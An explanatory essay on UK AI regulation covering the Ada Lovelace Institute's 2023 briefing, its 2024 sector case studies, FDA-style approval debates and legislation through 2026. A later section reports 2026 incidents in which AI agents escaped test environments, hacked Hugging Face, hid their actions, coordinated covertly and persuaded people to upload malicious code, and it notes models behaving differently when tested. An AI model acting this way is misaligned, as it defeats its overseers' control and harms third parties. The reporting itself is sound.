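# The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Mission critical" briefing: lessons for AI safety from other regulated sectors

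## The October 2023 briefing and its argument

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Mission critical: Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* in October 2023, days before the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The sixteen-page policy briefing is about how Britain regulates industries such as medicines, food, finance, transport and energy, and what the people who govern AI could learn from them. The institute argued that if AI is becoming as important as those industries, it needs regulators with comparable legal powers, money and information.

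The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body in London. The Nuffield Foundation set it up in early 2018 with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the trade body techUK and others. The institute describes itself as more concerned with what kinds of society people want to build than with what kinds of technology, and its criticism of the summit reflects that outlook.

### The summit's agenda and the complaint against it

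The UK Government deliberately kept the summit's agenda narrow. *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) limited it mainly to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as using a model's new abilities for biological or cyber attacks. The second was loss of control, in which advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. Officials acknowledged that AI can also discriminate, spread misinformation or automate work on a large scale, but they thought the OECD, the Council of Europe and national policymaking were better places to deal with those problems. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people.

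The Ada Lovelace Institute called this too narrow, because AI systems were already harming people who had little protection. Its staff also objected to the word "frontier". In *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, a post on the institute's website, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) pointed out that the frontier moves and that there was no agreed test for which models are on it, which makes it a poor target for regulation. Their colleague Andrew Strait, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, thought the term let existing models escape attention altogether.

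It is hard to tell how widely others shared the complaint. The institute wrote that "many within industry, academia and civil society" had rejected the summit's focus, but its footnote cites only one article, by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson in the journal *Science*. *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023), which covers 24 events held before the summit, reports that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda and raised deepfakes, bias and lost jobs as additions. However, the government wrote that summary itself and warned that it did not represent a consensus.

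The complaint is stronger against the government's division of labour. Leaving everyday harms to domestic policy makes sense only if that policy can handle them. Britain's policy was a white paper of March 2023, in which the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles to AI but gave them no new legal powers.

### From transformative technology to infrastructure

The briefing accepted, for the sake of argument, the government's premise for the summit that AI would transform society and the economy, and considered what would follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself thought it "plausible – if far from guaranteed" that AI would soon play a fundamental part in critical services, from healthcare to the payment of benefits.

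If the premise holds, AI becomes infrastructure that other essential parts of the economy depend on. For example, companies build their own products on foundation models, which are single AI models capable of many tasks. By 2023, such models already powered features in the Bing search engine, Microsoft's office software and the language app Duolingo, and a handful of companies controlled the leading models. A fault in a foundation model can pass into everything built on it.

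Britain regulates infrastructure of this kind rather than leaving it to its makers. The institute reviewed the stated aims of the regulators for medicines, food, finance, aviation, rail and roads, energy, nuclear power and communications, and found a recurring aim that products should be safe and that the public should be able to trust them. Several of these regulators also have a secondary objective, such as growth or competitiveness, alongside their main duty. Ofgem, the energy regulator, must above all protect consumers, and its objectives also include enabling competition and innovation. The institute concluded that AI needs governance as comprehensive and robust as these sectors have, and warned that without it Britain would risk losing public trust, and the benefits of AI with it.

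The briefing's argument is conditional on AI mattering a great deal, so a reader who doubts that it will can accept the reasoning without concluding that AI needs a special regulator. The argument was aimed at ministers, who could not consistently raise that doubt because they had announced that AI would be transformative. They had also promised not to "rush to regulate".

The weaker step in the argument is from importance to regulation. The institute chose industries that already had regulators, which partly explains why it found statutory regulation in all of them. It did not examine an industry such as business software, which has no safety regulator of its own even though hospitals and banks depend on it. Importance alone may not explain why Parliament regulated medicines and aviation, since visible deaths probably contributed to those decisions.

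### Four kinds of harm, and a remedy for each

The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing argues that regulators have met AI's problems before. It sorts the harms of AI into four kinds, using a scheme that Davies and Birtwistle had set out in September 2023, and matches each kind with a harm from another industry and the rule that deals with it.

Supply chain harms come from making a product. In AI they include poor working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or copyrighted work. The institute draws a parallel with nuclear sites, where regulations limit workers' radiation exposure. These limits protect people who may never buy the product, and they apply regardless of how well it works.

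Accidental harms occur when a system fails or does something nobody anticipated, such as when a self-driving car crashes or a program that screens job applications discriminates. Medicines can also fail or injure people, so they require pre-market approval. Before selling a medicine, a company must provide evidence that it is safe and works, and a regulator must accept that evidence. A drug developer may have to do this even to move from one stage of development to the next.

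For misuse, such as generating misinformation with a chatbot, the institute drew on rules against money laundering. "Know Your Customer" rules require financial firms to monitor transactions and report to the authorities or face heavy fines. This makes firms partly responsible for what their customers do.

Systemic harm is harm to society or the economy that arises even when each product works as intended. The institute's AI examples are the concentration of market power and the combined effect of misinformation on democratic institutions. In energy, boilers and power stations can all work as intended and still warm the climate. Inspecting each one would not reveal the problem, so the remedy applies to the whole sector. Ofgem has a statutory duty to contribute to Britain's 2050 net zero target, and it introduced schemes for renewable electricity, renewable heat and energy efficiency.

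Loss of control, half of the summit's agenda, does not fit clearly into this scheme. It is closest to accidental harm, but the comparison with medicines is loose. Drug approval assumes that a product will behave in patients much as it did in trials. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) reports that participants in one session at Bletchley worried about future systems that might consider actions their developers neither anticipated nor intended. None of the four industrial examples involves such a product.

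### Powers

Remedies are of little use without someone to enforce them, and the institute said that effective regulators have powers, resources and information.

Powers come from statute. A statutory regulator is a public body whose duties and enforcement powers an act of parliament sets out. Its opposite in this debate is the voluntary commitment, a promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. In none of the sectors it described, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote, did anyone consider self-regulation sufficient. It welcomed the safety practices that the government had just published for developers of foundation models, but not as a replacement for law. Legislation, it suggested, could give all regulators a common set of powers over AI, including:

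- conditions and penalties for AI developers, which regulators could apply before any harm occurs
- the right to demand information about people, policies, practices, data and models from companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and to make companies release it more widely where appropriate
- independent audits and evaluations of a system's performance and likely effects before a company deploys it
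- in some cases post-market monitoring, which means collecting and acting on evidence of harm after a product is in use
- legal liability along the whole AI supply chain, both to deter bad behaviour and to provide redress, a route by which a person harmed can complain and obtain a remedy.

The briefing focused on developers for a practical reason, which the institute had explained three months earlier in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Many British regulators can examine a technology only once somebody sells or uses it. Foundation models are developed earlier in the supply chain, so the company best able to fix a fault may be outside the regulator's remit, and responsibility falls on the business that bought the tool.

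The list is less drastic than the comparison with medicines might suggest. An audit before deployment is weaker than pre-market approval, because a company could receive a bad result and release the system anyway unless a regulator had the power to stop it. The institute did not specify such a power, or say which systems would need an audit or how dangerous a system would have to be before monitoring became compulsory.

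### Resources

On money, the institute set out the income or spending of seven regulators in 2022 beside their staff numbers.

| Regulator | Annual revenue or expenditure | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | £154m | 1,102 |
| Ofgem (gas and electricity) | £142m | 1,187 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | 1,270 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120m | 1,177 |
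| Food Standards Agency | £100m | 2,945 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90m | 671 |
| Office of Rail and Road | £36m | 336 |

The briefing compared these budgets with that of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of advanced models and that ministers turned into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. The Taskforce had £100m over 18 months, or about £67m a year. That is nearly twice what the rail and road regulator had, but less than any of the other six. It is also in line with *Regulating AI in the UK*, in which the Ada Lovelace Institute had put annual funding in comparable fields at tens of millions of pounds or more. The sum was therefore not small, but the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that it was a one-off, whereas a regulator must pay inspectors every year. The Taskforce also differed from the regulators in that it did research and enforced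 nothing.

The table's figures are rough. One column mixes revenue with expenditure. The Food Standards Agency's figures imply about £34,000 per employee, compared with £100,000 to £140,000 for the other six bodies, so its financial and staff figures probably do not cover the same operation. The table also omits the Financial Conduct Authority, although the institute discusses it elsewhere. These problems hardly matter for an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is all the institute wanted.

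AI regulation may not need funding on that scale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its comparison. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, and oversees some 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer things to inspect and, on this view, would be unlikely to need as much money. This is a sound point about a regulator that deals with a few large developers. It weakens the institute's case less, because British regulators have much smaller budgets than the FDA and because the institute wanted oversight of AI wherever people use it, in policing and benefits offices as well as in laboratories.

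### Information, and two climate bodies

Regulators also need to know what is happening in an industry and what may go wrong next. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that in 2023 the government relied largely on AI companies for this knowledge, which created a danger that rules would come to suit those companies. The Institute looked to climate policy for an alternative and compared two bodies.

The United Nations created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate science for governments, and several people had proposed an equivalent for AI. The institute was wary of the idea because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which it thought made the panel cautious. It also drew a lesson from the history of climate policy, in which governments spent decades treating climate change as a question for more research when they already had enough evidence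 to regulate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute preferred the Climate Change Committee as a model for an AI body. The committee is an independent statutory body that advises on UK climate targets and reports to Parliament on progress. Because it answers to Parliament rather than ministers, it can take a longer view than the government of the day. Its remit is broad but clear, and it can draw on expertise from many disciplines. The institute wanted an AI body to have the same independence, include social scientists and members of the public, and judge policies as they take effect. It did not want such a body to become an excuse for delaying regulation.

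The institute conceded the main difficulty, which is that both climate bodies rest on a scientific consensus about the danger, and there is no such consensus about AI. It did not raise the difficulty of measuring progress. The CCC can compare measured emissions with a legal target, but a British committee on AI would also need a number to report against, and it would have none at least until Parliament decided what it wanted to reduce.

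### How much the comparison proves

The Ada Lovelace Institute added a disclaimer under its table of harms that it was neither endorsing the listed measures nor judging whether they are effective. The table is a good answer to the claim that AI is so new that regulators must start from nothing, but it is not evidence that customer checks reduce money laundering, let alone that similar checks would stop people misusing a language model. The institute used only desk research at this stage, and the case studies it commissioned came a year later.

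*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons for AI from disasters in aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, much the same industries that the institute held up as models. The hazards it identifies include standards that companies can easily game and symbolic compliance, where a firm satisfies the form of a rule without changing what it does. Companies could treat an AI audit requirement the same way. Even so, work that draws on nuclear safety, aviation, medicines and finance for domestic AI rules is "quite optimistic" on the whole, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review. That finding describes researchers' attitudes and doesn't settle whether these sectors' approaches would work for AI.

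The choice of which industry to copy also matters. Aldo Faisal, who directs a research centre on AI in healthcare, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that Britain's pragmatic regulation of medicine would suit AI better than more restrictive regimes such as the nuclear industry's. The institute listed both industries as examples without choosing between them.

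### The doubts of 2023

The briefing's scepticism about the technology has aged worse than the rest of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute could not tell whether 2023 marked the start of an epochal change or the top of a hype cycle. It questioned whether methods that needed ever more data and computing power would keep producing gains at the same rate, and cited an estimate that the computing costs of AI development would exceed the GDP of the United States by 2037 if efficiency did not improve.

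AI progress has sped up since the briefing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and has found that the length of task leading models complete half the time doubles within months. Developers also now get more capability from the same amount of computing. The institute's argument depended on AI becoming important enough to need governing like infrastructure, which looks far more likely now than when the institute wrote the briefing.

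"Mission critical" called the summit's extreme risks "hypothetical". For misuse, the word was already too strong in 2023. The chair's summary of one Bletchley session, in the UK Government's collection, recorded that GPT-4 and similar models made cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons slightly easier for unskilled people. For loss of control, the word was fair at the time. The summary of another session described current systems as relatively easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning towards a goal. That description no longer holds, because models now work through long tasks as agents with little prompting, and developers have published cases of their own models misbehaving. Those cases were not catastrophes, and the most extreme outcomes remain hypothetical. But the institute treated present harms and frontier risks as rivals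 for attention more than it needed to, since the audits, monitoring and information powers it asked for would help against both, as Davies and Birtwistle had pointed out in September.

### Reception

The only outside authors known to have cited the briefing are Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, in *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023), a position paper from the University of Southampton. They quoted its sentence on the summit's narrow focus and thought the criticism reasonable, but partly defended the organisers. They argued that no other forum seemed about to produce international cooperation on long-term risk, and that it was not obvious this cooperation had held back work on nearer-term risks. They did not discuss the briefing's comparison with other industries.

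Two weeks after the summit, the campaign group Connected by Data published a round-up, *Data Policy Digest* (2023), with links to scores of articles, speeches and reactions. The digest mentioned talks by the institute's Francine Bennett and the vacancy for the institute's next director, but not *Mission critical*.

The briefing's argument spread further than the briefing itself, mostly because the institute's staff repeated it. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, gave it to journalists through the Science Media Centre, in places almost word for word. In the same round-up, two scientists, Alina Patelli and Nicole Wheeler, called the summit's scope appropriate, though Wheeler regretted the shift from foundation models to frontier ones, which she thought would make it harder to regulate systems already in use. On the summit's first day, the institute joined AI Now, the Center for Democracy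 & Technology and others in signing the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). The signatories argued, as the briefing had, that regulating for safety helps innovation, and cited the life sciences, cars and aerospace as evidence. They also wrote that experience had shown that enforceable mandates tackle AI's harms better than voluntary measures do. This went further than the briefing, where a note under the table had declined to judge effectiveness. The institute took up that question in *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), with commissioned studies of medicines, finance and carbon emissions.

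## The 2024 case studies of medicines, finance and carbon emissions

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *New rules?* on 31 October 2024. Smakman and Davies based it on case studies by outside specialists: Dzintars Gotham and Melissa Barber on medicines; David Fagleman, Jesse Griffiths and Mick McAteer on finance; and Rebekah Diski and Rosie Collington on carbon emissions.

All three teams asked the same five questions: what regulators try to achieve, what mechanisms they use, how the public benefits, who in the supply chain bears liability and the cost of compliance, and how restrictions affect research and the size of the market. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from regulators, industry, universities and civil society, and held a roundtable for each sector.

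The institute picked these sectors because journalists and policymakers already cited them as models for AI, they differ in age, aims and methods, and all three combine heavy investment with high risk. The choice left out aviation and nuclear power, where engineers try to prevent a single catastrophic failure. Some of the specialists had already dealt with the institute. In *AI in Financial Services* (2023), Fagleman, Griffiths and McAteer had thanked Davies for an interview.

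### Medicines

A new drug normally goes through at least three phases of clinical trials. Researchers begin with a small group of healthy volunteers, to check basic safety, and finish with large numbers of patients with the disease. They compare patients who take the drug with a control group on outcomes called endpoints, such as survival or tumour size. A drug generally moves to the next phase only if it reaches predefined thresholds.

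The company then asks the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) for permission to sell the drug. If the drug contains a new active substance, the agency consults an independent panel of medical experts, the Commission on Human Medicines. Permission means that the drug is safe and works. Whether the health service will pay for it depends on a separate judgement by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which weighs the drug's price against the length and quality of life it adds. NICE can advise against a drug that works no better than a cheaper one. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reported that in March 2026 the two bodies made their separate judgements at the same time.

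Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report side effects through the Yellow Card Scheme. Drugs with new active substances carry a black triangle on the packet, typically for five years, to show that the MHRA is monitoring them closely. If reports of harm are disproportionate, the agency can investigate and withdraw its permission.

This last stage works badly. Smakman and Davies cite an estimate that around 90% of adverse drug reactions in Britain go unreported. Regulators also approve many medicines on condition that the company does further studies. Research on cancer drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency found that companies did not meet 47% of these requirements on time. There is no equivalent figure for Britain.

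Smakman and Davies thought better resourcing would help, but the American record suggests that money is not enough. The FDA is much richer than the MHRA and monitors medicines more actively. Yet *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study which found that, five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to study them further. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because a company that runs its own model can record how people use it without waiting for the kind of reports doctors file about medicines.

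Patients injured by a medicine also have little chance of winning in court. Every drug harms some of the people who take it, so a side effect does not prove that the drug was faulty. Britain has set up schemes that pay compensation without proof of fault, but only after particular scandals. One scheme compensated victims of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and another compensated patients given blood contaminated with HIV or hepatitis C.

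### Finance

Unlike medicines regulators, which approve products, financial regulators approve firms. Before a bank can trade, it must explain to the regulators how it will govern itself, what business it will do and how it will follow the rules. Its senior staff must pass a "fit and proper" test of their honesty, competence and financial soundness. The bank must also keep enough resources to manage its risks for as long as it operates.

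The Bank of England monitors the financial system as a whole. Each year it runs a stress test to work out whether the largest institutions would survive several serious but plausible shocks at once. If the results are poor, regulators can require banks to hold more capital. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to a test for systemic harm.

A stress test covers only the disasters its designers think of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that institutions ran such tests before the 2008 crash but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, where testers attack an AI model to find its faults.

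Finance also makes named people responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can publicly censure, fine or suspend a senior manager who breaks the conduct rules. The regime began in March 2016, and by early 2024 regulators had successfully concluded only three such cases against senior managers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. So few cases could mean that the threat of punishment deters misconduct or that regulators rarely carry it out, and the case studies do not show which.

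Customers of financial businesses have an easier route to redress than patients do. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles their disputes with those businesses free of charge. Smakman and Davies thought a similar service for AI would also tell the government where AI was harming people.

### Carbon emissions

The Climate Change Act 2008 binds public authorities rather than companies. Its target for 2050 was originally an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels and has been net zero since 2019. Parliament limits the country's total emissions in each five-year period by setting a carbon budget about 12 years ahead, on the advice of the Climate Change Committee (CCC). Ministers choose the policies to stay within it. The CCC reports on their progress every year, and citizens can go to court if they think the government is failing in its legal duty.

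In July 2022 Friends of the Earth and other campaigners won such a case in the High Court (Diski and Collington, 2024, *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK*). The judgment led the government to publish a revised strategy in March 2023, which campaigners also challenged in court. The government has since issued another plan outlining policies for the fourth, fifth and sixth budgets (Knox and Wolfgramm-King, 2026, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*). Campaigners can use the courts to get a better plan, but the Act contains no penalty for missing a target, and there is no guarantee that ministers will carry the plan out.

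The Act's effect on emissions is hard to isolate. Britain's territorial emissions have fallen by about half since 1990, but they were already falling when Parliament passed the Act, mainly because power stations switched from coal to gas and manufacturing declined. Britain met its first three carbon budgets comfortably. One of the Act's designers told Diski and Collington that these budgets were "basically pointless" because they demanded so little. In 2023 the CCC found credible policies for only a fifth of the cuts needed over the following decade. The committee did its job by making the shortfall public, but it had no power to make ministers close it.

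### Regulation after disasters

Two of the three regimes grew out of disasters. Thalidomide led to the Medicines Act 1968, which brought in more rigorous drug testing. British banks largely regulated themselves until 1979, then regulators supervised them lightly until the crash of 2007–8. After the crash, Parliament created new regulators and separated household banking from investment banking, and banks had to hold minimum amounts of capital.

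Smakman and Davies concluded that governments should not wait for complete evidence about AI, because regulators often need legal powers to gather that evidence. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had asked how Britain could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes *New rules?* as demolishing Sunak's argument.

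The Climate Change Act was the exception, because Parliament passed it to prevent future harm. It followed the failure of a voluntary approach. Labour had promised in 1997 to cut emissions by 20%, but by 2003 it was not on track to do so, largely because the environment department could not persuade the departments for transport, industry and buildings to act. A campaign by more than 100 organisations, competition between the parties and a government review of the economic costs of climate change then produced a rare consensus, and only five MPs voted against the Act.

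Even this example gives limited support for regulating AI early. A heatwave in 2003 had already killed tens of thousands of people in Europe and raised public concern. Scientists had also been collecting evidence for decades, without needing a regulator's powers. The Act is therefore a precedent for legislating before the worst harm arrives only when the evidence already exists. The voluntary targets that failed were the government's own, so they are only indirect evidence about whether companies keep their promises.

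### The six lessons

Smakman and Davies drew six lessons from the studies:

1. AI needs independent institutions with legal powers and enough money. Statute protects the operational independence of regulators in all three sectors, but cuts in public funding have left the MHRA reliant mostly on industry.
2. Regulators or other independent bodies should decide how to measure safety. Medicines regulators publish guidance on endpoints, and a committee of the Bank of England decides how much cash and other liquid assets banks must hold.
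3. Secondary objectives such as growth can get in the way of safety. Parliament gave the MHRA a duty to consider the industry's interests in 2021, and financial regulators a competitiveness objective in 2023. Experts in both sectors saw a conflict with the regulators' main duties.
4. Several independent bodies should check one another, as NICE does when it advises against a drug that the MHRA has approved.
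5. Monitoring should continue after release, because an AI system can change with new data or fail in a new setting. The evidence from medicines is mainly of how badly this can go.
6. People who suffer harm need a route to redress. The financial ombudsman is the main model.

The third lesson has the weakest support. Smakman and Davies cite research finding that two-thirds of medicines approved through accelerated review were no better than existing treatments. These drugs also had more safety problems and withdrawals. The research is a strong argument against assuming that faster approval helps patients, but it is weaker evidence about growth objectives, because regulators may speed up a review to help patients who have no other treatment. Smakman and Davies also give no matching figure for drugs that went through ordinary review, many of which may be no better than existing treatments either.

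The finance case study found that deregulation between the 1960s and 1980s produced growth but led to later instability. The City of London Corporation's *Regulating for growth* argues that too much regulation stifles investment and jobs, an unsurprising view from a body that promotes the financial industry. The two positions are compatible, because a growth objective could help the economy and weaken consumer protection at the same time. Ministers would then have to decide how to trade growth against consumer protection.

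Finance also complicates the fourth lesson, because having many regulators has made coordination harder and some people think the smaller ones are easier for industry to influence. Even a strong check like NICE is not fully insulated from politics, since it can judge each drug independently but ministers can influence the standard it applies. In December 2025 the government promised, as part of a trade deal with the United States, to raise the price at which NICE considers a drug cost-effective, according to HSF Kramer's *Pharma key UK developments from 2025* (2026).

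Smakman and Davies acknowledged that three bodies of regulation could give only a partial picture, and they did not claim that AI is equivalent to medicines, banking or carbon emissions. Much of their evidence is interviewees' opinions, which are useful for finding out where a regime goes wrong but cannot measure how much harm it prevents. None of the studies compared a regulated sector with a similar unregulated one.

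### Whether an AI model is like a medicine

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the most popular of these comparisons ten months before *New rules?*. For the report, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA oversees medical devices in its highest-risk class. A company must agree a testing plan with the FDA, give it wide access to information and satisfy it at a series of "approval gates" before it can test such a device on people or sell it.

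Stein and Dunlop wanted such a gate, with compulsory third-party audits, for the most capable foundation models, and a second gate for uses in high-risk areas. This would have let a regulator stop a release, a power the October briefing had not specified. The six lessons from 2024 do not include this demand.

The main difficulty is deciding what the regulator would test. A company develops a medicine to treat a particular condition, and specialists broadly agree on how to measure success, for example by survival rates or tumour size. A foundation model can write code, give medical advice or help plan a fraud, and it has no equivalent measures. Stein and Dunlop acknowledged that the FDA judges safety in narrow contexts and that its methods might miss systemic risks and unexpected abilities.

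Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, set out what the FDA's method depends on. In their definition, approval regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto, and it works for drugs because several conditions hold:

- A molecule stays the same after approval. Developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product.
- Doctors know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely it is. Nobody has a comparable list for AI.
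- A rejected drug sits on a shelf. Someone could steal a model before it reaches the regulator, so the danger may begin during development.
- Officials can see who is testing a drug and what they find. AI developers share much less.

They also raised the possibility that a model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which a pill cannot do. The problem has become more pressing since 2024, because evaluators now find that leading models often suspect they are being tested.

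The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI 10 Key Insights* (2024) concluded that the FDA's approach translates most directly to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does its job. It found the challenges "potentially intractable" at the level of the foundation model. Stein and Dunlop put their main gate at that level because it is the most obvious point at which risks can spread. The two disagree because regulators can measure safety best in a finished product, but by then a fault in the underlying model may already have reached thousands of other products.

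Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval of AI models. Regulation created some of the conditions that make approval work for drugs. For example, the FDA can see trials partly because the law makes companies register drugs before testing them on people. AI also has some useful features, since training a leading model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice. Better tests and experience with milder rules could also make approval more practical.

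An AI regulator that authorised companies and held their managers responsible, as financial regulators do, would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Smakman and Davies suggested conduct rules of this kind for AI developers, though such rules would work better for a few large companies than for thousands of people modifying a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The costs of approval

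Critics of drug-style licensing object to the FDA itself as well as to the analogy. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, responds to a White House adviser's remark that companies might have to prove advanced models safe "just like an FDA drug". The FDA approved beta blockers, a type of heart drug, years after Europe did, and the article cites experts' estimates that the delay led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because they get the blame when a drug hurts people but rarely when a delay does. It adds that delaying a general-purpose AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because it would hold back medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once.

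The point about blame is a good one, and any approval system for AI would need some way to count the benefits people lose while they wait. The article's comparison of timescales is weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current, but the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and trials. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main burden of approval is the testing before a decision, not the decision itself. Testing an AI model could be much quicker than trials that follow patients for years. The article also leaves out the harm the FDA has prevented, most famously by keeping thalidomide off the American market.

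The article instead proposes voluntary testing and shared standards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute rejected that approach in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, after companies had broken earlier commitments, saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". Broken promises are a good reason for binding rules, but not necessarily for a veto over every release. A law could require companies to test their models and publish the results without making them wait for permission.

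Approval may also protect large companies from competition. Small drug developers commonly sell their inventions to bigger firms that can afford the trials and paperwork, and the same could happen in AI. Stein and Dunlop suggested lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This would help most start-ups, although a small company with a dangerous model would still need close attention. Carpenter and Ezell, however, add that approval may work best in an industry with only a few firms, because a regulator can keep track of them.

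In a 2023 Ada Lovelace Institute study, Stein and Dunlop recommended compulsory industry fees to keep regulators independent. A year later, however, some interviewees for the Institute's *New rules?* said that such fees give companies leverage over their regulator. The amount of leverage may depend on how the government collects the money. The MHRA charges companies for its services, while financial regulators raise a levy across their sector. A company has less leverage if it owes a levy whatever the regulator decides than if its next application will help pay the regulator's staff.

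## Legal powers over AI companies since 2023

In its October 2023 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for conditions and penalties for AI developers, access to their information, independent audits, monitoring after release, and liability with a route to redress. A country has adopted one of these measures only if a law in force provides for it. A parliamentary committee's recommendation is a weaker form of official acceptance, because ministers can reject it. Promises, speeches and amendments that Parliament has not passed count as neither adoption nor official acceptance.

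Adopting the briefing's recommendations would not prove that it had any influence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted to add duties for foundation models in June 2023, four months before the briefing came out. In Britain many groups were asking for similar powers, so ministers could have taken the idea from any of them.

### Promises of a British law

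Rishi Sunak's government kept its promise not to "rush to regulate". In February 2024 it responded to the consultation on its white paper and confirmed that existing regulators would apply the five principles without a new law, but it conceded that every country would eventually need legislation, once governments understood the risks better. It also raised the possibility of binding duties for the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. This was closer to the institute's position than the white paper was, but the government set no date.

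That May, the Commons science committee published its last report before the general election. According to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee said the sectoral approach was right but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it fell short.

Labour won the election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024 made a similar commitment but did not list an AI bill. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) recorded in October 2026 that the government still had not introduced one.

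The closest equivalent is a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that ministers had not used the power by mid-October. The law is in force, but companies have no new duties under it until ministers make regulations.

The government has been more willing to ban particular uses of AI than to regulate the companies that make it. In an October 2026 speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. A ban like this punishes the person who misuses a model but does not give a regulator the right to inspect the company that built it, which was the gap the institute had complained of.

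### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Pressure for a law grew in the summer of 2026, when AI agents did things their operators had not intended. In the best-known case, which Rough describes, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal test, went online, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, also reported incidents.

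Narayan described the common pattern to Parliament on 7 September in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. In one case an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not set up. Some tried to persuade people to act for them, for example to upload malicious code.

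Narayan also gave reasons not to overreact. All the incidents happened in testing or development, sometimes after staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He thought existing security advice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

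That is an argument for better practice, but it also supports compulsory rules, because more advice may not be enough if developers already had good advice and did not follow it. Narayan added that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Compliance did not protect them, so some of the responsibility has to fall on whoever runs the agents. A law that covered only companies would still have missed one of those responsible, since AISI is part of the government.

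The incidents also exposed a gap in the institute's 2023 list, which covered audits before a company deployed a system and monitoring once the product was in use. These agents caused trouble between those two stages, inside the organisations that were testing them. Carpenter and Ezell had foreseen danger during development, although they were thinking of theft.

### The October amendment

The government responded with funding and planning before it considered legislation. In September, Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. On 12 October, in a second written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he told Parliament that the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy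 and drinking water, and was then in the House of Lords. He wanted ways to identify and report near misses and to learn from AI incidents.

A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) read it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article on the website UnHerd. She wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and be covered by the bill.

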